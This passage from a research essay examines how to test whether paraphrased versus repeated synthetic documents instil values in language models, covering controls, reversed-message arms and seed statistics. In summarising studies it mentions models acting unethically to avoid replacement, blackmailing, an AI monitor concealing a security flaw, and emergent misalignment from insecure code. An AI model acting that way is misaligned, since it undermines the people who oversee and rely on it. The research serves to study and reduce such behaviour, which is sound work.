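*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) separates variety in style from variety in topic. Some of the rewriting methods it covers produce documents in many styles on much the same topics, while another produces documents on many topics in much the same style. Slocum and colleagues' pipeline can change both at once. To separate their effects, an experimenter could write one set of documents in many styles from a fixed list of statements, and another in a single style on many topics. If the set with many styles does no better than paraphrases on the indirect tests, the improvement in the original experiment probably came from new information. Searching the documents for the subject of each test question would take less work, and the experimenter could then report results separately for questions whose subjects never appear in the documents.

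The amount of text may have differed too. The synthetic documents average about 500 tokens, but the description for one false fact, about a 2022 referendum in Kansas, is only about 165 words, or a little over 200 tokens. If its paraphrases kept that length, 40,000 of them would total more than 8 million tokens, less than half as many as 40,000 documents. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole result, because belief in most of the false facts appeared with 1 to 5 million tokens. But that threshold comes from more direct tests, and wider integration may need more text.

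A separate comparison did control for tokens. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the usual synthetic documents and another on plain explanatory texts that stated the false fact without a fictional setting. The plain texts were shorter, so the researchers generated more of them to match the total token count. The synthetic documents still worked better. Something other than the amount of text must have helped, though the invented settings could have added facts as well as variety.

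Even the lowest setting in the diversity experiment had up to 40,000 wordings of the same description, so the experiment can't show whether paraphrases work better than exact copies.

### Twenty passes over 2,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, first without keeping the amount of training constant. They trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief in the false facts typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. By 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible facts was high on direct questions, while belief in the least plausible facts continued to rise.

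The fixed-step runs described earlier used more passes over smaller sets to keep the number of training steps the same. With eight documents per batch, one pass over 40,000 documents takes 5,000 steps, as do twenty passes over 2,000. Far fewer documents were then enough to teach the more plausible facts, so small sets had probably done badly in the first series mainly because training was short.

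For one blatantly false fact, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50% when the training set was cut from 40,000 documents to 2,000. The number of training steps was the same, so short training can't explain the drop. It could come from less varied wording, the loss of supporting details in the removed documents, or overfitting to the 2,000 that remained.

This is compatible with the finding that diversity hardly affected direct questions, because the experiment that varied the number of prompts always used 40,000 texts, whereas here each of 2,000 texts appeared twenty times. For an implausible fact, avoiding exact repetition may matter more than having many kinds of document. Training on the 2,000 documents and nineteen paraphrases of each would test this, because it would fill the same 5,000 steps without adding new settings. If belief returned to 80%, varied wording would be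 enough to explain the difference, provided the paraphrases were faithful. If belief stayed at 50%, the missing information would be the more likely cause.

Using fewer documents saves a developer little money. Writing 40,000 documents for one fact cost about $80 with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. At the higher price, 2,000 documents would cost $4. But checking 2,000 documents is much less work than checking 40,000, so the result is still useful when accuracy matters.

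### Rising curves without a copies arm

Two very different experiments found that models answer more questions correctly as the number of paraphrases grows, but neither included extra copies of the original text. The earlier one, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), used Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023. GPT-4 wrote 910 multiple-choice questions and ten paraphrases of each passage. The team trained three models, each with 7 billion weights, on either the original text or the paraphrased dataset.

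| Model | Before training | Original text | With ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

In all three models, accuracy rose with every increase in the number of paraphrases, but so did the amount of training. Ovadia and colleagues trained for at most five epochs, so a model in the original-text arm was trained on each passage at most five times. Ten paraphrases give ten presentations in a single epoch, so the two arms could not have had equal exposure, whatever number of epochs the team chose. At a fixed batch size, the larger dataset also takes more steps per epoch.

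Ten copies might have worked as well as the paraphrases, or they might have done more harm than training on the original text did. Llama 2 lost 13.4 points of accuracy when trained on the original text, so most of the paraphrases' 17.3-point lead over the original text only made up for that loss. Ovadia and colleagues hypothesize that knowledge "must be repeated in numerous ways", which combines repetition and variety, and their curve can't separate their effects.

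The test is another source of uncertainty. Before seeing any of the text, all three models scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some wrong options are implausible, such as cafeteria food and the colour of the factories in a question about what led to the 2023 car workers' strike. GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the paraphrases, so the two may share phrasing. The number of paraphrases also overstates their variety, at least in places. Two of three sample paraphrases of a sentence about the International Emmy Awards are identical.

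Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and 468 open questions, which a language model graded. They trained Llama 2 7B on the articles plus 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 variations of each. Every run lasted two epochs with batches of eight, so the number of steps grew with the number of variations. If each text is one training example, the totals are roughly these:

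| Variations per article | Texts | Steps in two epochs | Presentations of each article, in any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 30 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,287 | 322 | 22 |
| 40 | 4,797 | 1,200 | 82 |

The learning rate rose throughout the first epoch and fell throughout the second, so it averaged about half its peak in every run, and its sum over all steps grew about fortyfold, as did the number of steps. The paper's plot of training tokens shows that they increased too. Abonizio and colleagues chose two epochs after preliminary tests, possibly because further passes over the articles hadn't helped, but tests used to choose settings can't replace a copies arm with the same schedule.

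The curves show that not all extra training text improves accuracy. One method turned the articles into instruction-style exercises, and its accuracy stayed close to that of training on the articles alone. The researchers suspect this was partly because of how they generated the exercises, so the result doesn't show what accuracy more copies of the articles would give.

Comparing methods at the same number of variations is more informative because the runs have about the same number of steps. A method with four prompts did better than plain paraphrasing. Three of the prompts asked for a simple, an encyclopedic or a terse style, and the fourth asked for questions and answers. Abonizio and colleagues take this as evidence that several prompts work better than one. However, without the question-and-answer prompt, the method did about as well as plain paraphrasing, so the three styles added little.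 The question-and-answer prompt alone did better than the three style prompts together.

That benefit may partly reflect the test. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the rewritten texts, and Abonizio and colleagues worry that it produced similar questions for both, although they checked that none were the same. When Llama 2 rewrote the articles instead, removing the question-and-answer prompt reduced accuracy by less, and questions and answers alone no longer had an advantage. This could also be because GPT-4o writes better questions than Llama 2. A test written by people would help to distinguish these explanations.

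The paraphrase curve would have been much easier to interpret with one more run that trained on the 117 original articles for 22 passes, using the same schedule as the ten-variation run. The two runs would have had the same number of presentations and steps, and also the same number of tokens if the paraphrases kept their sources' length as instructed. Any remaining difference in their results would then have come from the rewriting, the variety, or the resemblance between the paraphrases and the test questions.

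## Testing what the model learned about values

An experimenter can test whether a model has learned the date of the Ellory Charter by asking for it. To test whether the model has adopted Article 4, the experimenter has to put it in a situation where it has made a mistake that nobody else will notice, and see what it does. Its behaviour depends on more than the facts it remembers. Training text can change that behaviour by dwelling on mistakes in general, by showing an assistant that reports one, or by explaining why reporting matters. Two arms can differ in all of these ways even if they match in tokens, steps and factual statements.

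### Stated and enacted values

A test of Article 4 can ask for knowledge, agreement or action:

| Test | Example | How a model could pass without the value |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | "What does Article 4 require?" | It memorised the article. |
| Endorsement | "Should you report a mistake that nobody would notice?" | It learned which answer people expect. |
| Choice without a cost | The model finds a wrong shelf mark it assigned last week and has time to report it. | It would have reported the mistake before training too. |
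| Choice with a cost | Reporting the shelf mark means missing the user's deadline. | It recognises the situation as a test. |

Baines and colleagues gave tests of most of these kinds to the two dispatcher models described earlier. The models had scored about the same in conversation, but one followed the fictional charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. A quiz asked 14 questions about each of the seven clauses. Other questions asked how the models would choose a crew, how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, and whether to keep to a fairness policy when another supplier was cheaper.

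The two models responded differently to cost. The crew favoured by the charter cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one on average. When Baines and colleagues set the price difference themselves, the first model kept choosing the charter's crew as it became more expensive, while the second chose it less and less often. In a related experiment, a model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. A test that rewards quotation could therefore favour the copies arm without measuring the value.

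The Google DeepMind team saw the same gap while training Gemini 3 Flash to have certain traits. According to *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, early midtrained models could list the traits when asked for important principles, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also found that some failures hardly appear in a single exchange. For example, a model can only give up a correct position under pressure after the user has pushed back.

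Training can also damage a model in ways that look like good or bad values. Some of the Gemini models became worse at using software tools because the synthetic conversations contained no tool use, and in a test this can look like a refusal to do something harmful. Unreadable answers can also be misleading. One of the models that Baines and colleagues midtrained on profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 62% when 2% of its finetuning examples were changed to favour profit even more clearly. The drop didn't reflect a weaker preference for profit, because the other 38% of answers were unreadable and none chose the charter's crew. The copies arm is more likely to suffer this kind of damage, so the charter experimenter should report unreadable answers separately and check that every model can still do ordinary catalogue work.

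The test scenarios need checking too, and *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) shows one way to do it. Its medical cases contain phrases that express a value, such as a patient's preference for one treatment. A model reworded each phrase ten times, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and also wrote a version with the value reversed. The decisions of three leading models changed sharply only after the reversal. For the charter, each scenario should come in several wordings, plus a version in which the assistant's earlier work turns out to be correct. A model that reports a mistake in that version has learned to report mistakes whether or not it made any. Google DeepMind suspects that this happens when too much of the training text has the form "if X then Y", because a model can lower its loss by always doing Y.

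### When the topic alone changes behaviour

OpenAI's midtraining study shows why an experiment needs an arm trained on the opposite message. OpenAI trained one version of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs face a temptation and behave well. It trained a second version on the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and a third version skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

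On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model midtrained on good examples scored best and the one midtrained on bad examples scored worst, as expected. On five of seven chat tests, however, these two models scored about the same. In the other two, the model trained on good examples blackmailed less, and the model trained on bad examples showed more concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third model on all seven tests. In tests where the three models acted through software tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

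If OpenAI had compared only the good examples with no midtraining, it could have credited the chat results to the examples being good. OpenAI suggests instead that both sets of documents made alignment more salient to the model. Another possible explanation is that the bad examples also taught the model about good behavior, because every document explains why the AI avoided the alternative, so even the bad examples describe the good option. One bad example, a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw, is summarized as offering lessons for safer design. A model could learn from this that keeping quiet was wrong. Extra training alone could also explain the results, since no arm trained on 340 million tokens of neutral text.

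The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The baseline chose the misaligned option in 45% of questions related to the documents. Adding bad examples, at about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, and adding good ones lowered it to 9%. Removing most text about AI lowered it to 31%, which is hard to explain if text about AI helps regardless of whether it shows good or bad behaviour. But after later training on conversations and safety, the model with the bad examples was also less misaligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early makes it easier for later training to remove. The benefit of including text about AI may therefore appear only after that training.

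An opposite-message arm doesn't show what the style of the documents contributes. To control for style, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had a model write one set of advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution, and another based on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. Each set had about 18,000 documents and 45 million tokens, with similar lengths and diversity. Models trained on the control set refused fewer harmless requests, but also gave in more often to prompts designed to extract harmful answers. Comparing the constitution arm with an untrained model would therefore understate how much the constitution's content helped models resist such prompts.

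For the charter, let C be the rate at which a model reports its mistakes after training on the charter documents. Let O be the rate after training on a reversed charter, which tells assistants to carry on silently, and N the rate after neutral library documents in the same style. If the charter and its reversal push equally hard in opposite directions, then

$$\text{effect of the message} = \frac{C-O}{2}, \qquad \text{effect of the topic} = \frac{C+O}{2} - N$$

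If the rates are 55%, 45% and 30%, the message contributes 5 points and the topic 20. Without the reversed arm, an experimenter would attribute all 25 points to Article 4. The assumption that the original and reversed messages have equal force is doubtful, because most models already lean towards honesty, but even a rough estimate would show a topic effect this large.

The topic doesn't always have the larger effect. In the dispatcher experiment, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on charter documents, 5% after profit documents and 37% after unrelated text, which gives an effect of 42.5 points for the message and 10.5 for the topic. The test was set in the same invented world as the documents, much like OpenAI's multiple-choice questions. A topic effect is most likely to be mistaken for a value in tests further from the training text.

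A reversed charter should differ from the original only where it must. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which studies how models rank competing values, has a suitable template that reverses the clause ranking one pair of values and leaves the other clauses, their wording and their order unchanged. The template also has three wordings of each clause and five clause orders, so that no result depends on a single phrasing. In the charter documents, the experimenter would reverse Article 4 and any remark that depends on it. For example, minutes that praise an assistant for reporting would have to praise it for carrying on instead. Otherwise, the reversed documents would repeat the ambiguity of OpenAI's bad examples.

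### Descriptions that contain demonstrations

A document about a rule can also show somebody following it, which gives the model something close to an example of the task. About half of the charter documents in the dispatcher experiment included such a demonstration. Two sample memos show the difference, using a clause that breaks ties in favour of the crew with more deferrals (times it has had to wait). One memo works through a case in which a clerk chose the wrong crew out of four, and identifies the right one. The other explains how the rule works and how to correct a faulty record.

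Baines and colleagues tested what the worked cases contributed by replacing them, for every clause, with the same number of tokens of description. They used a model with 12 billion weights and 50 million tokens of charter text. The control, midtrained on unrelated text, followed the charter 22% of the time. This rose to 37% with descriptions alone and 65% with the usual documents. About two thirds of the 43-point gain from the usual documents therefore depended on the worked cases.

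The true share may be larger, because the descriptions contained some examples. The descriptive memo includes a small worked case in which one crew has three deferrals and another has one, and it states which should go first. The size of the loss is unclear in the narrower experiment described earlier, which removed demonstrations of only the two clauses missing from finetuning. Baines and colleagues report that the benefit was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in one model and 0.35 in the other, which could mean either the fraction lost or the fraction that remained.

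Most of these results come from one training run per condition, and the controls show how much single runs can vary. Four control models with 27 billion weights were trained on different amounts of unrelated text and no charter documents. After the same finetuning, they followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, with no clear trend as the amount of text grew. A 10-point difference between two such models would therefore be weak evidence of a real effect. The 28-point loss from removing demonstrations is more convincing, particularly since the controls for the 12-billion-weight model varied less, from 18% to 29%.

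A paraphrasing model can add demonstrations that nobody asked for. "Assistants must report their own mistakes" might become "When an assistant noticed its error, it reported it at once, as the charter requires." This version keeps the rule and reads like an ordinary rewording, but it also shows the behaviour. The experimenter should mark demonstrations on the list of statements and count them in each arm. If ten of the forty documents that state Article 4 show an assistant reporting a mistake, the copies arm has 100 demonstrations, and the varied arm should have the same number.

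### Rules with and without reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that the reason given for a behaviour can affect how a model generalises from it. They wrote two specifications that explained the same preferences for certain cheeses, one by their affordability and the other by their connection with America. They trained one copy of a small model on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy given the affordability explanation went on to prefer affordable items in fields such as art and transport, while the other endorsed more pro-American political positions.

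The main comparison used three specifications with the same five rules for AI agents that might act unethically to avoid replacement. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third divided them into many detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. The amount of training text was the same for all three, and each result is an average of four training runs.

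Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced misbehaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues also looked for reasoning in which a model twisted its own rules to justify a harmful act. In one model, this occurred in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In another, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The specifications with subrules and with reasons were equally long, so the advantage of reasons over subrules can't come from having more material to write about.

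The comparison with the bare rules is harder to interpret because the bare-rules arm has more repetition as well as fewer reasons. Its specification is shorter, so spreading it over the same number of tokens makes each statement appear more often. If it is a quarter as long as the others, and the documents draw evenly on every part, its statements appear four times as often. The model that wrote the documents may also have added its own reasons when given only rules, which would make the measured benefit of reasons too small.

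The charter experiment holds reasons fixed, but the cheese result suggests a way to test whether the paraphrases preserved them. If the originals say, as in the earlier example, that a library can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about, a model that learned this reason should also report a reader's mistake, even though Article 4 covers only the assistant's own work. If only the model in the copies arm reports it, the experimenter should check whether the paraphrases dropped or changed the reason.

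### Better text or more text

Anthropic's experiments on staged ethical dilemmas suggest that the quality of answers can matter far more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues began with a model that misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new answers using extra instructions, such as being open about uncertainty and working within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant reasoned more about its values in these answers, and training on the best set of them lowered the rate to about 3%.

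To check that dataset size wasn't responsible, Kutasov and colleagues cut some of the datasets to exactly 8,000 conversations each and got similar results. This rules out the number of conversations as the explanation, but not their length. Answers that discuss ethics may be longer than answers that simply decline, in which case 8,000 of them would contain more tokens.

Increasing the amount of the same kind of text from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%. But 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice did equally well. The two datasets differ in the situation, the assistant's role and the amount of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any of them. It does show that token count is a poor guide to how much a model will learn about values.

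The advice conversations went through several rounds of drafting. In the last round, a model read each conversation alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of the dilemmas instead of about 1%. When an earlier step that improved the users' questions was left out instead, the rate was 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

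One round of rewriting produced an 18-point effect, so comparing paraphrases with copies could mislead if the paraphrases also change the content. That rewriting deliberately changed the advice and its reasons, which a paraphrase shouldn't do. But a capable paraphrasing model may improve a weak argument without being asked, and is more likely to do so if it is told what the text is for. For the charter, the paraphrasing model should receive only the document it is rewording, not the charter or the experiment's purpose.

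Kutasov and colleagues also varied the amount of text about the constitution, but the smaller datasets were not random subsets of the larger ones. They expect that this difference in composition had no noticeable effect. Random subsets would have made that assumption unnecessary, and research on harmful training data suggests that the assumption isn't always safe to make.

### Fewer examples, more passes

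Betley and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions, in models trained on insecure computer code. An obvious way to study variety is to compare one pass over 6,000 such examples with ten passes over 600 of them. The larger set adds new situations as well as new wordings, as in the fixed-step runs by Slocum and colleagues.

The choice of the 600 examples also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how strongly each harmful example affects a model. Training on one selected 5% of the harmful data produced misaligned answers up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for another selected 5%. Removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the rate by 5 points or raise it by 10. These selections were deliberately extreme, and random ones should differ less. But an experimenter who uses only one small subset can't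 tell whether a result comes from a lack of variety or an unlucky draw. Training on several random subsets in separate runs would show which it is.

Repetition also changes how closely a model fits its training text. In most experiments in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment rose as training loss fell, whatever the learning-rate schedule. After the same number of steps, a model trained ten times on 600 examples will usually have a lower training loss than one trained once on 6,000. It may therefore show more of the trained behaviour, even if variety helps at any given loss. Plotting behaviour against training loss for both conditions would help to separate the effect of variety from that of fit.

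Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a simpler problem: a difference in answer length looked like evidence of how firmly models hold values. They trained a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the risky advice could misalign the model again, and they report that the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

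Format can have a comparable effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrites the prompts in three datasets without changing their content, for example as requests for advice, and finds that format alone can greatly change how much misalignment results. Kutasov and colleagues similarly compared documents about Claude's constitution with conversations, which they made by adding a question to each document and lightly rewording the document as the answer. Training on the documents led to better recall of the constitution, but the difference between the formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. In the charter experiment, all nine paraphrases of a document should therefore keep its format, such as that of a letter.

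### Diverse questions from concrete rules

In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) come closer to a controlled test of variety. They collected 257,609 short rules of conduct that reflect official Chinese values, then used a teacher model to generate two sets of 5,000 questions. The prompts for one set contained only an abstract value and a type of situation, while the prompts for the other also included a concrete rule. The same teacher answered every question without the value or the rule in its prompt. They trained two small models on each set with the same settings and three random seeds. The scores are percentages on a Chinese test of moral judgement.

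| Model | Before training | Questions from abstract values | Questions from concrete rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.5 | 83.1 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 | 53.1 | 66.0 |

The questions from concrete rules were clearly more varied. The average similarity between a question and its nearest neighbour was 0.70, compared with 0.87 for the other questions, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Wu and colleagues don't credit variety with the gains of 3.0 and 12.8 points. A concrete rule also gives the teacher something specific to ask about, which leads to more specific answers. The two sets had the same number of examples but may have had different numbers of tokens.

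Training on the abstract questions lowered the Llama model's score by 9.8 points, so most of the larger gain, its 12.8-point advantage, comes from avoiding that drop. Only 3.1 points are an improvement on the untrained model. A second pass over the data lowered both of Qwen's scores slightly, to 81.1 and 84.7, but the gap between them remained.

An older experiment, in *LIMA* (2023), has a similar weakness. It compares 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions vary widely, with 2,000 from wikiHow, where they all have much the same form. The varied set gave better results, but the paper acknowledges that the two websites may differ in other ways.

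### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that compares paraphrased with repeated value texts while matching tokens and steps. The nearest studies isolate a change in content, or change content and expression together:

| Comparison | What it isolates | What a test of wording would need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, and Tice and colleagues: good and bad examples | Content, apart from what the two sets share | A tenth of the good examples, repeated or paraphrased |
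| Lowet and Kurzeja: constitution and neutral handbook | Content | Paraphrases and copies of one set |
| Baines and colleagues: demonstrations and descriptions | Content | The same memos, repeated or reworded |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues: reasons and subrules | Content | One specification's documents, repeated or paraphrased |
| Kutasov and colleagues: with and without the final rewriting | Neither | Finished answers, repeated or paraphrased |
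| Rao and colleagues: safe answers before and after matching lengths | Neither, mainly length | Answers of equal length in one or many wordings |
| Wu and colleagues: abstract values and concrete rules | Neither | One set of questions, repeated or paraphrased |

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* also isolates content, since it compares different examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* isolates format, which is closer to wording. *LIMA* isolates neither content nor format.

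The charter could supply the missing test. Its copies and paraphrases already match in tokens, steps and statements, so the experimenter mainly needs a reversed version of each. Suppose the four models report their mistakes at these rates:

| | Original ten times | Original plus nine paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 40% | 55% |
| Reversed charter | 30% | 43% |

Looking only at the first row, paraphrasing seems to have strengthened the value by 15 points. But paraphrasing the reversed charter also increased reporting, by 13 points, although those documents recommend silence. The gap between the charter and its reversal grew only from 10 points to 12. On the earlier assumption of equal force, the effect of variety on the value itself is

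$$\frac{(55-43)-(40-30)}{2} = 1 \text{ point}$$

and the other 14 points come from something that both sets of paraphrases share, such as more attention to mistakes. If paraphrasing had instead raised the first row to 55% and lowered the second to 15%, the effect on the value would be 15 points.

Training on documents alone may change behaviour too little for any of these effects to be measurable. In the experiments of Li, Wichers and colleagues, training on documents about the rules and then on conversations that obeyed them cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Each charter arm therefore needs the same finetuning on catalogue tasks after the documents. Too much finetuning could hide differences between the arms by bringing them all close to a perfect score. One of the models in those experiments reached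 almost zero misbehaviour without the documents, after enough finetuning on conversations that included written reasoning.

The finetuning examples also need screening. Changing 2% of the examples was enough to override the dispatchers' charter, so a few catalogue tasks in which the assistant corrects its own earlier work without saying so could override Article 4. The four models might then behave alike, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that wording makes no difference.

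## Running the experiment and reading its results

Suppose the charter experimenter has matched the arms, trained one model per arm and collected 1,000 test answers from each. The model trained on varied paraphrases scores 60%, and the one trained on a single repeated paraphrase scores 55%. The 5-point gap could still be luck, because training twice on the same arm produces models with different scores. The experimenter has to repeat the runs to learn how much scores vary by chance.

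### Sources of variation

| Source | How to vary it | Question that a single draw leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Train again with another seed | Would a second run give the same result? |
| Draw of paraphrases | Have the same model write new ones | Were these paraphrases unusually good or bad? |
| Charter article | Test more articles, or write a second charter | Does the result hold for other rules? |
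| Test question | Write more questions about each article | Did these questions happen to suit one arm? |
| Sampled answer | Ask the same question again | Would the model answer differently next time? |
| Base model | Start from another pretrained model | Does the result depend on this starting point? |

A training seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator, which determines the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures both effects in models with 300 million weights, using five runs for each. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did, so fixing one of the two removes little of the variation. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports a similar pattern for finetuning.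 All the charter runs start from the same pretrained weights, but a different document order alone may make their scores vary.

The choice of base model may matter more. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The final losses were all within 5% of one another, but after finetuning on a new task, the models' accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park finetuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the finetuning seed mattered much less than the starting model, except in borderline cases. The models are tiny and the task is artificial, but the result is a good reason to repeat the main charter comparison on a second base model.

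Extra seeds also don't show how much results depend on the particular paraphrases if every run uses the same ones. Wu and colleagues trained with three seeds, but always on the same two sets of 5,000 questions, so the spread of their scores excludes variation in what the teacher model wrote. Writing nine new paraphrases of every charter document for each of seven seeds would take 25,200 texts, all of which need checking. A compromise that needs fewer texts is to write 18 per document and draw nine at random for each seed.

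### Why a thousand answers are not a thousand replications

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million independent observations, a mistake called pseudoreplication. The packets all share one seed and one simulated network, so the researcher has run the experiment only once. Likewise, 1,000 answers from one trained model all measure a single training run.

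If the answers were independent, a score of 60% would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1.5 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. By that calculation, any gap above 4.3 points is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. But if scores within an arm also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The gap would then exceed 4.3 points in about 31% of experiments even if the arms were equally good.

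Asking more questions reduces the variation only slightly. If the total standard deviation is 3 points and random variation in the answers has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the rest of the variation has a standard deviation of √(3² − 1.5²), or 2.6 points, however many answers the experimenter collects.

In the dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues, each percentage in the main results comes from 3,000 decisions by one trained model, which gives a standard error below 1 point. The scores of the control models discussed earlier varied much more, with standard deviations of roughly 4.7 points at 12 billion weights and 7.7 at 27 billion. Baines and colleagues explain that testing a model on more decisions takes little compute compared with training another model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also has one run for each of its 104 combinations of models and finetuning datasets,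 and includes a warning that its intervals omit variation between runs.

Test questions are often related too. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when the analysis allowed for shared passages. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked each question in six wordings and counted the question, not the wording, as the unit. If the charter test has 20 questions on each of nine articles, in five wordings each, it has 900 prompts but only 180 questions and nine articles. The experimenter should average the answers within each article, then average the nine article scores to get one score per trained model.

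### How many seeds are enough

With four seeds per arm and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{4}+\frac{3^2}{4}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval extends about 2.45 times that in each direction, or ±5.2 points. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because eight runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A measured advantage of 5 points would therefore be compatible with no effect.

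Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the effect to detect. For σ = 3 and δ = 4, this gives 8.8, or about nine seeds per arm. Correcting for the small number of runs raises it to ten. Detecting 2 points instead of 4 would take about four times as many.

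Pairing can reduce these numbers. In each pair, both models start from the same weights, see the source documents and general text in the same order, and later get the same finetuning with the same seed. The experimenter subtracts one score from the other and analyses the differences. If scores in the two arms have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the differences have variance

$$V = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

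| Correlation | Standard error, four pairs | 95% interval, four pairs | Pairs needed to detect 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | ±6.8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | ±4.8 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | ±3.0 | 5 |

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) points out that pairing lowers the variance only if the results are positively correlated. If they are uncorrelated, the interval is slightly wider than for unpaired runs, because four differences give a poorer estimate of the standard deviation than eight scores. Sharing a seed may produce little correlation here, because the charter arms train on different wording from the first batch and small disturbances early in training can lead to quite different models. The experimenter should measure the correlation in a pilot.

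Pairing by question and by article is more dependable, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a coding test with 164 questions. Comparing two typical models question by question, and averaging several answers to each, reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. This makes the comparison of two finished models more precise, but it doesn't show how two other training runs would compare.

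Whether the nine articles count as a sample depends on the claim. If it concerns only the Ellory Charter, the articles are fixed. If it concerns rules in general, the effect on other articles might be different. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates these cases for game-playing agents tested on different maps. Adapted to the charter, with S pairs of runs and A articles, the calculation is

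$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V}{S} + \left[\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A}\right]$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of the true effect between articles, and the term in brackets applies only to claims about other rules. With V = 9 and four pairs, the standard error is 1.5 points for this charter. If the effect varies by 6 points between articles, it is 2.5 points for rules in general. Doubling the pairs to eight lowers that only to 2.3, so a second charter would be a better investment than more seeds.

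For larger experiments, *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) offers a method that handles both kinds of uncertainty. Software repeatedly draws random samples of the seeds and the test items separately, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. In the charter experiment, the software should draw whole articles instead of single questions.

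A consistent direction across a few seeds is weak evidence. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, questions based on concrete rules did better with all three seeds. If chance alone determined which arm won, all three pairs would favour the same arm 25% of the time. It takes six pairs to bring that probability below 5%. The size of the gain provides more evidence. If we treat the arms as unpaired and the scores as normally distributed, the published standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0 for the Qwen model imply a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 4.8 points around the gain of 2.97.

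### A staged plan for a small budget

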